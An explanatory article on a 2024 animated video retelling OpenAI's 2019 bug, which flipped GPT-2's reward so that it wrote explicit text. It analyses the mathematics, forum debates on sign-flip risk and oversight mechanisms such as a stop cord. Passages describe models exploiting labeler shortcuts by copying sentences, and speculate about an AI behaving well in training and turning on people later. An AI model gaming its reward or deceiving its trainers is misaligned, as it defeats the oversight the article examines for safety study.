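# "The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd": the 2024 Rational Animations video and the OpenAI bug behind it

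## The 2019 experiment and the bug that reversed it

*The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* is an animated video that the YouTube channel Rational Animations released in January 2024. It retells a 2019 accident at the AI company OpenAI, in which a programming error reversed the training of GPT-2, a language model that researchers were teaching to write cheerful text. By the end of the training run, the model wrote only sexually explicit text.

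A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of text, so it can continue any passage a user gives it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) took the version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and tried to change its style by asking people which of its outputs they preferred. Researchers now call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a learned prediction of human judgments. RLHF suits goals that people can recognize but cannot write down as a formula, such as cheerfulness in prose.

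### Teaching GPT-2 to write cheerfully

GPT-2 had learned from web pages, so the researchers first trained it further on BookCorpus, a collection of novels, to make it write fiction. They then gave it excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens (words or parts of words), and it wrote 24-token continuations. Labelers paid by the data company Scale AI read each excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one. In an earlier version of the task, they had rated continuations from 1 to 10, but good labelers used that scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model's writing changed.

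The written instructions told labelers to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and the mood that the events implied. They also told labelers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as "strongly negative", and not to choose it "even if it expresses a positive attitude". The instructions for a companion task, in which labelers picked the most vividly descriptive continuation, had no such rule.

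People cannot read millions of continuations, so the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the labelers' choices. It started as a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer, which gives each continuation a single score, r. The method treats the probability that a labeler picks a given continuation as e^r for that continuation, divided by the sum of e^r over all four. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' real choices as probable as possible, which raises the score of whatever they picked and lowers the scores of the other three. A kind of text that labelers never pick sinks to the bottom. (The loss function that the paper prints for this step lacks a minus sign, and nothing links that slip to the bug.)

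In the last stage, GPT-2 wrote about two million continuations, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted GPT-2 to make high-scoring continuations more likely.

With the signs correct, the method worked. After 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the untuned model's 88% of the time. Three labelers judged each of 1,024 excerpts, and the majority vote counted as the result. OpenAI's 2019 blog post announcing the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, also gives 88%, but the paper's introduction gives 86%. In one excerpt, three people come to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. In the untuned model's continuation, one of the three asks to speak to an officer. In one of the trained model's continuations, the constable stands up and smiles, "obviously pleased to see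 them".

The result required only 5,000 comparisons from the labelers, and quadrupling that to 20,000 brought no clear gain. Two labelers who saw the same four continuations agreed on the best one only 38% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking. Ziegler and colleagues also warned that the people who judged the final model came from the same pool as those whose choices had trained it. The 88% therefore measures how well GPT-2 learned these labelers' preferences, which may not match what the researchers cared about.

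The paper's summarization experiments show that labelers' preferences can differ from researchers' even without a bug in the code. Labelers were told to penalize inaccurate summaries but not copying, and the trained models copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones that people had written, but the researchers did not.

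### The training reward and the KL penalty

GPT-2 did not train on the reward model's score alone. The quantity that training tried to raise was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

where

- x is the excerpt and y is the continuation
- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that continuation
- ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model, before this training, would write y after x
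- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would write it
- β is a positive number that sets the weight of the second term.

The second term is the KL penalty. Suppose the model in training has become a hundred times as likely as the original to write some continuation. The ratio is then 100, its logarithm is about 4.6, and R falls by 4.6β. The average of this logarithm over everything the model writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is measured in nats here because the logarithms are natural. For the cheerful-text task, the researchers adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats, raising β when the divergence was too high and lowering it when the divergence was too low.

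Labelers judged only the mood of the text, so the researchers relied on the KL penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. Ziegler and colleagues also did a run without the penalty, in which a classifier of Amazon reviews provided the score instead of human labels. Given three unrelated excerpts, the model responded to each with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily easily". The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive.

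RLHF later became a standard step in training chatbots. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most implementations still use a KL penalty as of 2026.

### What went wrong

Ziegler and colleagues describe the accident in one paragraph, section 4.4, "Bugs can optimize for bad behavior". Someone refactored the code, reorganizing it without meaning to change what it did, and accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. This made positive scores negative and negative scores positive, so training favored the lowest-scoring text. Because of the rule in the instructions, that text was sexually explicit. The model "quickly learned to output only content of this form", even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

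The paragraph gives no date or sample outputs. It mentions labelers giving explicit text "very low ratings", but in the published method they only picked the best of four continuations, so the accident may have happened in the earlier version, which used ratings from 1 to 10. It also doesn't explain why the model produced sexual content in particular when the instructions condemned all offensive content equally.

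It does address a puzzle about the signs. A reversed reward, it notes, normally leads to gibberish, but this bug "also flipped the sign of the KL penalty". Read quickly, this seems to make matters worse. If the bug turned r into −r and the penalty into a bonus, training would pursue

−r + β log(π/ρ)

and the second term would now reward GPT-2 for writing things that the original model would almost never write. Negating the whole of R gives exactly the same expression. Either way the result should be gibberish, yet the paper reports natural prose.

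The account makes sense if "the reward" means the whole of R and the KL term changed sign once more inside it. The inner flip turns R into r + β log(π/ρ). The outer flip then negates everything:

−( r + β log(π/ρ) ) = −r − β log(π/ρ)

The KL term has changed sign twice, so it is a penalty again, but the score has changed sign only once and is reversed. Training therefore pushed GPT-2 toward the text that labelers would like least, while the KL penalty still pushed it to stay fluent. This is an inference from the reported result, because OpenAI did not publish the faulty code. Flipping r alone would have had the same result, but then the remark about the KL penalty would be unnecessary.

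The structure of the code that OpenAI did release makes such a mistake easy to imagine. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), Hugging Face's reproduction of that code, explains that the program calculates the KL term separately for each token and then adds the reward model's score at the last one. The sum therefore combines two quantities, each with its own sign. The guide itself writes the KL term as β times the log ratio, without the minus sign that makes it a penalty.

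### A worked example

A small example shows how much the second flip matters. Suppose there are only four kinds of continuation and β is 0.5 (an illustrative value, since the real β varied during training). The original model writes plain text with probability 0.79, cheerful text with probability 0.20, explicit text with probability 0.01 and gibberish with probability one in a billion. The reward model gives plain text 0, cheerful text +2 and explicit text −5. Gibberish gets 0 because it is neither happy nor sad.

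For correct training, the best possible model has an exact formula. Multiply each original probability ρ by exp(r/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to one. Call this distribution π*. Rearranging its definition gives r = β log(π*/ρ) + β log Z, and putting that into R gives

average R = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

Z does not depend on the model being trained. The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so R is highest when π equals π*. Lambert gives the same derivation in full. In the example, exp(r/β) is e⁴ (about 55) for cheerful text and e⁻¹⁰ (about 1/22,000) for explicit text. Cheerful text rises from 20% of the output to 93%, and explicit text almost disappears.

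The bug replaces r with −r and changes nothing else, so the best model is proportional to ρ·exp(−r/β). The multiplier for explicit text becomes e¹⁰, about 22,000, which raises that text's share from 1% to 99.6%. Gibberish stays negligible because its multiplier is 1 and its original probability was tiny.

If R is negated without the second flip, the average becomes −β log Z + β KL(π, π*), so training pushes the model as far as possible from π*. KL divergence is convex in π, so a blend of two distributions never scores higher than the better of the two. The maximum is therefore a model that writes only one of the four kinds of text, and such a model scores −r + β log(1/ρ). Explicit text gets 5 from its bad score and 2.3 from its rarity, for a total of 7.3. Gibberish gets 0 from its score and 10.4 from its rarity, so the maximum is a model that writes only gibberish.

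| Continuation | Original probability | Score r | Share after correct training | Share after the actual bug | Value if R is negated and the model writes only this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.79 | 0 | 6.7% | 0.4% | 0.1 |
| Cheerful | 0.20 | +2 | 93.3% | about 0 | −1.2 |
| Explicit | 0.01 | −5 | about 0 | 99.6% | 7.3 |
| Gibberish | 0.000000001 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 | 10.4 |

The example understates the incentive to write gibberish. GPT-2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, so there are 50,257²⁴ possible continuations of 24 tokens, with an average probability of about e⁻²⁶⁰. With β at 0.5, a string that unlikely would receive a bonus of 130, which no plausible score could outweigh. The automatic adjustment of β would have made the problem worse, because β would have risen as the model strayed, increasing the bonus for straying.

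These figures describe the optimum for each objective, which a real run may not reach. Ziegler and colleagues found that even after two million continuations, their trained models still fell clearly short of the theoretical best. But explicit text was easy to reinforce because some would have appeared from the start. Each training batch held 1,024 continuations, so at a starting rate of 1%, about ten per batch would have been explicit. The formula also suggests why the model produced sexual content rather than other offensive material. When two kinds of text have equally low scores, the flipped objective favors the one the original model was more likely to write, and that model had just been trained on a large collection of novels, which probably included many sex scenes.

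The KL penalty didn't prevent this either. If a model restricts itself to a kind of text that had probability p under the original model, and otherwise keeps the same relative probabilities, its KL divergence from the original is log(1/p) nats. If explicit text had an original probability of 1%, the divergence would be 4.6 nats, well within the 10 that the researchers allowed. For gibberish with an original probability of one in a billion, it would be 20.7 nats.

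### The stop cord

Ziegler and colleagues wrote that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord could have prevented the accident "by allowing any labeler to stop a problematic training process". A worker on Toyota's assembly lines who sees a defect can pull the cord to stop the line.

This only helps if labelers see the model's output while it trains, as they did in one of the project's two set-ups. There, the researchers collected comparisons throughout the run and retrained the reward model on them 19 times after the start. OpenAI put the delay between a sample and its label at about 30 minutes. The proposal suggests that the faulty run worked this way. If so, labelers were reading increasingly explicit text during the night and could only keep marking it as bad. That could not correct the model, because better labels made the reward model more consistent in giving explicit text the lowest scores,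 and the flipped objective trained GPT-2 to produce the lowest-scoring text.

A cord depends on a labeler who understands that something is wrong and is willing to halt an expensive run. Automatic checks would not need such a labeler, but the obvious one, monitoring the KL divergence, would have missed this bug. According to *Lecture 10*, from the teaching material that accompanies Lambert's book, practitioners watch this divergence during training, and a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Here the penalty was still working, so the divergence would have looked normal. The set-up with continuous labeling offered a better signal. The researchers regularly had labelers compare two continuations from the current model with two from the original, to track how often the current one won. In a reversed run it would almost never have won, and a program monitoring the win rate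 could have stopped the training while everyone slept.

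## How the bug was argued over before the video, 2019 to 2023

Some writers on the risks of advanced AI had worried about a reversed goal before OpenAI's accident gave them an example. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article he last edited in December 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Its designers have given it V, a function that scores every possible outcome exactly according to human values. An AGI that maximizes V would bring about the best future it could, but adding a minus sign to its program would make it maximize −V and bring about the worst.

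Yudkowsky calls this a hyperexistential risk. The term covers any AGI that leaves things worse than if it had promptly wiped out humanity and turned the universe into paperclips, the stock example of a goal unrelated to human welfare. He argues that designers should keep an AGI far from any design that would lead to such an outcome. He doesn't think they can do the same for ordinary extinction, because anything powerful enough to save the world is already close to something that would destroy it. Engineers can only try to prevent the errors that separate the two, as they do with a calculator that might give −34 for 17 + 17. Outcomes worse than death are a much smaller target, because most simple goals would merely kill us and an AI has to single out the terrible outcomes before it can pursue them. Yudkowsky concludes that designers can stay well clear of these outcomes, and that even a tiny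 chance of them is worth reducing.

### Decoys and coarse labels

One fix he considers is a decoy. The designers give the AGI the function U = V + W, where W treats some harmless object, such as a piece of paper with a particular string on it, as the worst possible thing. If a cosmic ray flips the sign of U, the AGI covers the universe with those pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips.

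Yudkowsky thinks this would fail. A capable AGI would realize that nobody would ever have a reason to make the papers except that W ranks them as the worst outcome. It would therefore judge it safest to leave W out of any successor it built, and the successor would lack the protection. He then suggests having W penalize something that would happen at least once anyway, with a weight small enough that the AGI spends little effort preventing it.

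Anirandis, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, pointed out another gap in 2020: the error might reverse the sign of V alone, leaving −V + W. OpenAI's bug was of this kind, since its net effect was to reverse the reward model's score and leave the KL penalty unchanged.

A decoy would therefore have had to be part of the score, and even then it might not have worked. Suppose the researchers had told labelers to give their lowest rating to a harmless nonsense phrase. In the worked example above, explicit text has a score of −5 and an original probability of 1%. If the original model would write the phrase once in a billion continuations, the phrase would need a score below about −13 before the reversed objective favored it over explicit text. Even with such a score, GPT-2 would probably not have learned to write the phrase, because it wrote only about two million continuations during training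 and the algorithm can only reinforce text the model writes. A workable decoy would have to be text the model already produced occasionally, which is close to Yudkowsky's second version.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a different safeguard, which came up in the same 2020 discussions. It uses a function U, which scores worlds between 0 and 1, and a trivial feature of the world, X, which the AI can set to either 1 or −1. The AI maximizes X times U. It sets X to 1 if the sign is correct and to −1 if the sign is flipped, and in both cases it makes U as high as possible, so people get the same good world. This works only if the error comes after the multiplication. If something reverses U itself, so that bad worlds score near 1, the AI pursues bad worlds whatever the value of X.

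Yudkowsky would prefer an early AGI to do limited tasks and never hold a full description of human values, especially the part that ranks outcomes worse than death. If people teach it by labeling examples, he thinks they should give death and everything worse than death the same "bad" label. Flipping the sign would then not steer the AGI toward anything worse than death. He warns that the AGI might still learn the distinction during training.

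The GPT-2 experiment suggests how that could happen. Labelers picked only the best of four continuations, so in any single comparison the other three all got the same label. The reward model could still learn that some kinds of text were worse than others. A gloomy continuation would sometimes win against three that were gloomier, while an explicit one would almost never win. (In the earlier version of the task, with its numerical ratings, labelers marked the worst text directly.)

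A reader of the copy of *Separation from hyperexistential risk* on Arbital, a site for explanatory writing, had raised the general problem. The reader argued that value is mostly relative, so it is hard to learn what people want without learning just as much about what they don't want. Finding out whether someone values eating a cheeseburger, for example, requires comparing it with not eating one. Another reader pointed out that if coarse labels leave an AI unable to distinguish death from something worse, it will have no preference between the two when they are its only options.

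### When better values make the result worse

Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering in the far future, uses the reversed V on his website Reducing Suffering as his simplest example of a near miss, an AI whose goals are almost right but wrong in a way that makes the result worse than if no one had tried to give it human values. He calls this toy example SignFlip and describes it as "hopefully unrealistic". Error-correcting memory could deal with sign flips caused by cosmic rays. He finds human sign errors slightly more worrying, having made some in college physics problems, though he thinks independent teams and sanity checks could reduce that risk too.

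Tomasik's real-world example comes from the 2016 US presidential campaign. John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, received an email that claimed to come from Google and warned of an attack on his account. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff about it, and Charles Delavan replied that the email was "legitimate" when he meant to type "illegitimate". The mistake gave hackers access to the account. Tomasik notes that a gibberish reply would have done no harm. Similarly, a sign error in GPT-2's training that also reversed the KL penalty would have produced only nonsense.

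Tomasik concludes from SignFlip that the more precisely people specify their values, the worse the outcome, because the AI can aim more precisely at the opposite. If campaigners persuade the world to care about insects, a reversed AI will torment insects as well as people. OpenAI's experiment fits this pattern on a small scale, because the labelers had a rule against explicit text and the bug pushed the model toward it. In the companion task on vivid description, which had no such rule, the same bug would presumably have produced dull prose.

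He also gives a rough calculation, which supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that could physically exist. An AI that cares about suffering can prevent at most that millionth, whereas a reversed one could create nearly all the rest. If the chance of a reversal is above one in a million, giving the AI a concern for suffering does more harm than good on average. The calculation does not apply to goals such as making paperclips, because there are few paperclips for a reversed maximizer to destroy. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued only happiness would be safer under a sign flip than one that also cared about suffering, since its reversed goal would be a world without happiness, which need not contain any suffering.

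Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and takes no firm position on whether it holds overall. The calculation depends on a reversal that leaves everything else intact, and he expects a different error to cause far less suffering per mind. In his other example, an AI tries to fill the universe with happy minds but misunderstands happiness and creates minds with severe mental illness. Their suffering is a side effect rather than the AI's goal, as it is in SignFlip.

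### How likely is a catastrophe?

OpenAI's report added a real example to this debate. One reader quoted it in a comment on an essay about AI systems that model people, and wrote that a bug negating an AI's goal now seemed a more serious possibility. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News in 2019 called the accident a great illustration of how easily an AI can "go evil" when its developers aren't worrying about safety. Other commenters there were more interested in retraining GPT-2 themselves, or in whether Scale AI would sell its labeling service to hobbyists.

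The fullest argument took place on LessWrong in 2020, after someone asked whether the bug meant a hyperexistential catastrophe was no longer a remote possibility, and whether AI alignment research might then do more harm than good. One commenter replied that a sign error leads to the worst outcome only if almost everything else is right, because the AI needs a correct description of human values and the ability to act on it. Without that description, it would just use people as raw material. GPT-2 was far from meeting those conditions, and another commenter observed that its output "was nowhere near maximally bad". This is fair, because the text was the worst only by the labelers' instructions for a writing task, which cover very little of what people care about.

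Another commenter distinguished two kinds of system. The first starts with no knowledge and learns everything from the reversed objective. The commenter gave less than a one-in-a-million chance that such a system would kill everyone before anyone noticed a problem. It would most likely fail to learn at all, as had happened the many times the commenter had made this mistake. The second kind already knows a great deal about the world when its designers give it a goal, which it takes literally. A sign error in that goal could be disastrous, but the commenter doubted that anyone would build AI that way, and thought that anyone who did should worry about every way of misstating the goal, including a sign error.

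GPT-2 could already write fluent English, including some explicit text, before training with the reversed reward began. It was therefore not a blank slate, which is why it learned something coherent. It also had no goal that it understood and took literally, since training just made some kinds of text more likely. The order of events matters more than the small scale of the experiment, because chatbot developers also train a model to be competent before applying RLHF.

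The order in which an AI gains its capabilities and its goal also affects whether a reversed system could hide the error. The questioner asked whether an AGI might behave well during training and turn on people afterwards. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought this unlikely because an AI would need time to learn how to deceive, and its behavior would give it away before then. He allowed that this might not hold if the AI had the capabilities before the goal, but he did not expect developers to build AGI that way. GPT-2 did become fluent before it was given its goal, but fluency is far short of the ability to deceive its trainers.

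Many of the replies assumed that someone would notice the error. One commenter wrote that a reversed system would misbehave openly and people would turn it off, "as OpenAI did in fact do". That overstates what happened, since the researchers found the problem only after the run had finished. In a comment collected in *All of Dach's Comments + Replies*, the LessWrong user Dach argued that with GPT-2 the error became clear "very early on in the training process". It would have been clear to anyone who read the samples and knew what the model was supposed to write, but the people who could have stopped the run were asleep. A participant in a related discussion expected this to be normal, because computing time is too expensive for developers to pause training every night.

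Dach had a better argument, that most sign errors do not produce the exact opposite of what the designers wanted. A website that sorts comments in the wrong order shows the worst ones first, but if it counts each upvote as a downvote, the top of the page fills with comments that nobody has voted on, which is odd but not the worst possible result. GPT-2's objective fits this argument. The signs of its two terms can be wrong in three ways, and only one leads to fluent text of the kind labelers liked least. That error was no more complicated than the others, though, and OpenAI's programmers made it by accident.

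The other side's main point was that the accident had already happened once, at a major AI company. One commenter thought developers would be more careful, but that this would lower the probability by only about a factor of ten. Another participant started at roughly 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, and lowered that estimate about tenfold after hearing that people would switch the system off. Several people thought even one in a million was too high for such a bad outcome.

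None of these figures comes from a calculation. The commenter who put the blank-slate risk below one in a million went no lower partly because they generally distrusted very small probabilities, and said that nobody should act on a number chosen for that reason. Acting on it would be "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss determines what a person does. One in a million is also Tomasik's threshold, but for a different risk. The commenter was estimating the chance that an AI kills everyone, while Tomasik's calculation concerns an AI that creates as much suffering as it can, which is a much more specific outcome.

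A reversed goal can cause a catastrophe only if the error gets into the code, the system remains competent, people miss the problem for long enough, and the system can do great harm and stop them from intervening. The GPT-2 accident is evidence that the first three conditions can occur together. It is not evidence about the fourth, because GPT-2 could only write short passages of text and couldn't resist anyone. The argument that "it has already happened" therefore strongly supports the claim that such a bug can occur, but only weakly supports the claim that it could cause a catastrophe.

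The questioner later grew more worried about errors introduced after an AI is in use. The writer Gwern had described a system that keeps learning from live data. A programmer reverses the meaning of a yes-or-no setting in a database without updating the programs that read it, and the system starts to make whatever it was meant to improve as bad as possible. The questioner replied that careful developers would have tools to catch this. A commenter answered that many organizations have such tools, as well as careful staff and automated tests, but that all of these sometimes fail, and disasters happen when they fail at the same time.

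Those who took the risk seriously also argued that reducing it would take little effort. One thought that an extra hour or so of reading the code could have prevented OpenAI's bug. A commenter replied that the people in the discussion would not be writing an AGI's code, so they would have to persuade others to check for sign errors. The commenter thought that raising the subject might mainly convince machine learning researchers that concerns about AI risk were crazy, and that this harm would outweigh the benefit even if the risk were 1 in 30,000. The same commenter expected a bug like OpenAI's to happen again, without much effect on the world.

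## What the 2024 video says and where it departs from OpenAI's account

Until 2024, most of the people who argued about the bug were readers of specialist forums. Rational Animations then brought the story to a general audience. A forum user known as Writer started the channel with a partner to make animated videos about rationality and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to *Rational Animations video animation costs*, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy supported the channel in May 2023 and later recommended another €2.74 million over two years for animation, including videos about AI risk.

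Jai wrote the script for *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd*, and Writer reworked it. The narrator is Robert Miles, who also makes his own AI safety videos. He doesn't give his name, but he calls the series "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" his own, and the video's description credits that series to the account RobertMilesAI. Writer said, while discussing a mistake in a different video, that the channel's scripts go through several rounds of feedback and that the team tries hard to make everything true.

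### The story in the script

Miles opens by claiming that in 2019 "one OpenAI researcher made a typo" and created an evil AI. He then introduces GPT-2, which had learned to imitate eight million web pages. It could translate, summarize and answer questions, but it would just as readily write hateful or sexually explicit text, or help plan a crime. Miles says OpenAI found this unacceptable and set out to make the model follow human values, or at least OpenAI's own.

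The second part explains a simplified form of RLHF using characters. The Apprentice is the model in training, and the Values Coach is the reward model. Human evaluators rate the Apprentice's continuations according to OpenAI's guidelines, and the Values Coach learns to predict their ratings. Miles describes this as a chain of approximations. The Apprentice learns to satisfy the Values Coach, which approximates satisfying the evaluators, which approximates satisfying the guidelines, which approximate what OpenAI actually values.

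But the Values Coach is "kind of gullible", and the Apprentice could score well with strings such as "yes happily please kind thank for doggo apple helping pie". So OpenAI adds the Coherence Coach, which is the original GPT-2 and rewards only realistic text. The two coaches together form the Megacoach.

In the video, a researcher makes a small change to the code one night before heading home and accidentally reverses a variable. This would normally ruin the training and produce gibberish, but the program uses the reversed code in both the Coherence Coach and the Megacoach. The first reversal creates an "Incoherence Coach" that encourages nonsense. The second restores the Coherence Coach but turns the Values Coach into a "Dark Coach of Pure Evil". The Apprentice starts with ordinary text, the Dark Coach keeps pushing it toward more explicit text, and by morning the model writes nothing else.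 OpenAI then fixes the code and trains new models.

This matches the mathematics of the bug. The Megacoach is the full training reward R, and the two reversals change its parts as follows:

| Character | What it stands for | Correct training | After the first flip | After both flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values Coach | Reward model's score | r | r | −r |
| Coherence Coach | KL penalty | −β log(π/ρ) | +β log(π/ρ) | −β log(π/ρ) |
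| Megacoach | Full reward R | r − β log(π/ρ) | r + β log(π/ρ) | −r − β log(π/ρ) |

Miles says that both coaches "flipped again" at the second step, but only the Coherence Coach had flipped before. If the Values Coach had flipped twice, the training would have worked. He also suggests that the researcher deleted a single minus sign, which is possible if the program used the affected code in both places.

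The Coherence Coach leaves out half of the KL penalty, which can be split into β log ρ − β log π. The character represents the first term, which favors text that the original GPT-2 assigns high probability. The second term discourages the model in training from putting too much probability on any one continuation. Ziegler and colleagues describe this role of the penalty as "an entropy bonus", where entropy measures how varied the output is. With only the first term, the best strategy would be to always answer a given excerpt with the continuation that has the highest combined score. The bug reversed the second term twice, as it did the first, so the faulty run still rewarded varied text.

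### Where the script adds to the record

The video's researcher who makes a typo before going home is an invention, or at best a guess. The paper attributes the bug to "one of our code refactors" and doesn't mention who did it, when, or how many lines changed. Miles concedes halfway through that OpenAI "has never revealed the exact details", and he calls the deleted minus sign only plausible. But he opens by presenting the typo as fact, and near the end he says that "all of this really happened". The paper supports the reversed signs, the explicit output and the sleeping researchers.

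The script departs more seriously from OpenAI's account on the purpose of the experiment. The video's description gives the aim as making GPT-2 "as helpful and ethical as possible". In the run that went wrong, the researchers were trying to make it write cheerful fiction, and the ban on explicit text was one line in the instructions for that task. The researchers also weren't reacting to GPT-2's bad behavior. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an insider's history, dates a first prototype to mid-2017 and the start of a larger team to 2018, and describes the team's work as happening in parallel with GPT-2.

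The script's version has some basis in the researchers' longer-term aims. OpenAI described the project as a way to bring safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans", and hoped that such training could eventually teach rules like "don't lie". Jai and Writer present that hope as the task itself, which makes the story more ironic because an attempt to make an ethical AI produces an "evil" one. The actual reversal was narrower, because the researchers asked for happy prose and got the kind their instructions ranked lowest.

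Miles also describes people rating each continuation, whereas in the published method they chose the best of four. He may be right about this if the accident happened in the earlier version of the experiment, which did use scores from 1 to 10. Ziegler and colleagues dropped the scores partly because they made careless labelers hard to catch. If most honest scores were 7 or 8, someone could pass the quality checks by entering 7 or 8 every time.

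In the script, the Apprentice begins as an exact copy of GPT-2. This omits the earlier training on novels, a likely source of the explicit text. The novel-trained version also served as the Coherence Coach.

### Did the labelers make it worse?

In the most dramatic part of the script, a feedback loop develops. As the Apprentice's text becomes more sexual, the evaluators judge it more harshly, which teaches the Dark Coach more about what people dislike, and the Coach pushes the Apprentice further. Ziegler and colleagues don't describe such a loop. Their stop-cord proposal suggests that labelers saw the output during training, which the loop requires, but not that the labelers' answers made the output worse.

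The bug didn't need a feedback loop, because a reward model fully trained before the run began would already have given explicit text low scores, and reversing those scores would have been enough. In the cheerful-text task, with the signs correct, labelers split 50–50 between a model trained with continuous labeling and one trained on labels collected beforehand. That is weak evidence about the faulty run, though, because explicit text would have been rare in the early samples. A reward model trained only on those samples would have had few examples of it to learn from, so new labels might have mattered more.

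Whether labelers could have driven the escalation depends on how they gave their answers. Suppose they chose among four continuations, all explicit. Adding the same number to all four scores doesn't change the predicted choice, so the reward model learns only from differences between scores. If all four score −5, each has a 25% chance of being chosen, the same as if all four score +5. This comparison therefore can't teach the reward model that explicit text is bad.

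A labeler who had to pick one of several explicit texts would presumably take the mildest or the happiest, and the reward model would learn to score the cruder ones lower. The reversed objective would then favor the cruder ones. This would produce something like the script's escalation through a finer ranking of explicit passages, without requiring anyone to judge them more harshly.

The reward model would still have scored ordinary text above explicit text. At each update, the researchers retrained it from its starting point on all the labels collected so far, including those from before the run. They also added their regular comparisons of the current language model's text with the original's to the training data, and by the end of the faulty run these would have compared explicit text with ordinary text.

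If labelers were instead giving scores from 1 to 10, they could have given every explicit passage a low score. But labelers' scores tended to drift as the model's writing changed. Someone who had read hundreds of explicit passages might have started giving the lowest score only to the worst of them. Average scores could then have risen while the text got worse, which is the opposite of what Miles describes.

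The KL penalty would also have limited any escalation. If the faulty run had the same 10-nat target as the published one, the model's output could have narrowed to a kind of text that made up about one in 22,000 of the original model's continuations, but not to anything much rarer.

### Is a reversed sign "outer misalignment"?

Miles calls the accident "a particularly ridiculous example of 'outer misalignment'", which he defines as a training process that fails to optimize for what people want because they "failed to specify what you want correctly". The first half of this definition clearly fits. MIT's *Week 2*, from a course on AI safety, describes the problem as a gap between "intended goals and operationalized objectives", meaning those a system is actually trained on. The gap here was very wide. GPT-2 never received the labelers' instructions, and the goal reached it only as a number,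 so an error in that number gave it the wrong goal.

The second half fits less well, because the researchers had specified what they wanted. Their instructions asked for happy text and ruled out explicit text, and the labelers apparently followed them. The formula in the paper has the right signs, but the code didn't implement it correctly. Most programmers would call this an implementation bug and distinguish it from choosing a bad goal.

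A related term, specification gaming, shows the difference. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and compares it to the myth of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. In one well-known case, researchers wanted a simulated agent to stack a red LEGO block on a blue one, so they rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent learned to flip the red block over instead. The code worked as written, but the researchers, like Midas, had specified the wrong goal. OpenAI's researchers chose a sensible goal, which a bug in their code then reversed.

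The summarization models in the same paper, which learned to copy whole sentences, went wrong without any bug. Copying was an easy way to be accurate, and the labelers' instructions didn't rule it out. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying model had 26 correct for Reddit posts and 29 for news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries.

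Labelers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones by 96% to 4% for Reddit posts and 84% to 16% for news. Accuracy doesn't explain this preference, since the researchers thought the human-written summaries were accurate too and conveyed the overall message better. OpenAI attributed it to labelers wanting to work fast, which they could do by following the rule "if the summary copies, then select it".

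The two failures occurred at different points in Miles's chain of approximations. The sign error broke the link between the Apprentice and the Values Coach and left the rest intact. The copying came from further along, where the guidelines left out something the researchers cared about and the evaluators took an unintended shortcut. Correcting the sign completely fixes the first failure, and the normal runs show that the method works without the error. To fix the second, the researchers would have had to work out what they meant by a good summary and find a way to make evaluators judge summaries by that standard.

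"Outer misalignment" is therefore a fair label for the accident if it means only that the training objective didn't match what the researchers wanted. The copying summarizers are a much better example of how hard it is to say what we want. Miles partly acknowledges this when he says that other ways for an AI to become harmful will be much harder to avoid than the typo.

### The lesson and the four questions

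Miles asks viewers to remember that some of the smartest people in the world, with good intentions and "humans in the loop as a failsafe", tried to build a better-behaved AI, and that one small mistake made it do exactly what they were trying to avoid.

The word "failsafe" is the weak point here, because the labelers supplied the training signal but had no way to stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that every labeler should have something like Toyota's stop cord, but the script leaves this out. Without that lesson, viewers could easily think that human oversight had failed, when the people watching the output had no power to intervene.

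Miles ends the video by asking what would have happened if the model had been far more capable, if it had been out in the world instead of in a lab, if the mistake had been harder to spot, and if the bad behavior had been "something more serious than text". The first, second and fourth questions remove the conditions that kept the accident harmless. All four are reasonable questions, but the accident is little help in answering them.

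The paper does offer an answer to the third. The copying was much harder to notice than a stream of explicit text, since the summaries were fluent, mostly accurate and popular with the labelers. Ziegler and colleagues admit that they "failed to detect and penalize this behavior" while collecting the labels.

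## How the video was received and reused, and later training mistakes, 2024 to 2026

There is little public record of the video's reach. Writer posted the script on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum on January 18, 2024, where readers' votes gave it a score of 23. The only comment was a summary that the forum's staff had generated automatically. A post on LessWrong drew a short discussion. The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that uses text-to-speech software to read posts from both forums, released an audio version of *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd*. The Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, put the video's description and reading list on its blog. These outlets mostly serve people already interested in AI risk, and no course, news article or talk appears to have used the video.

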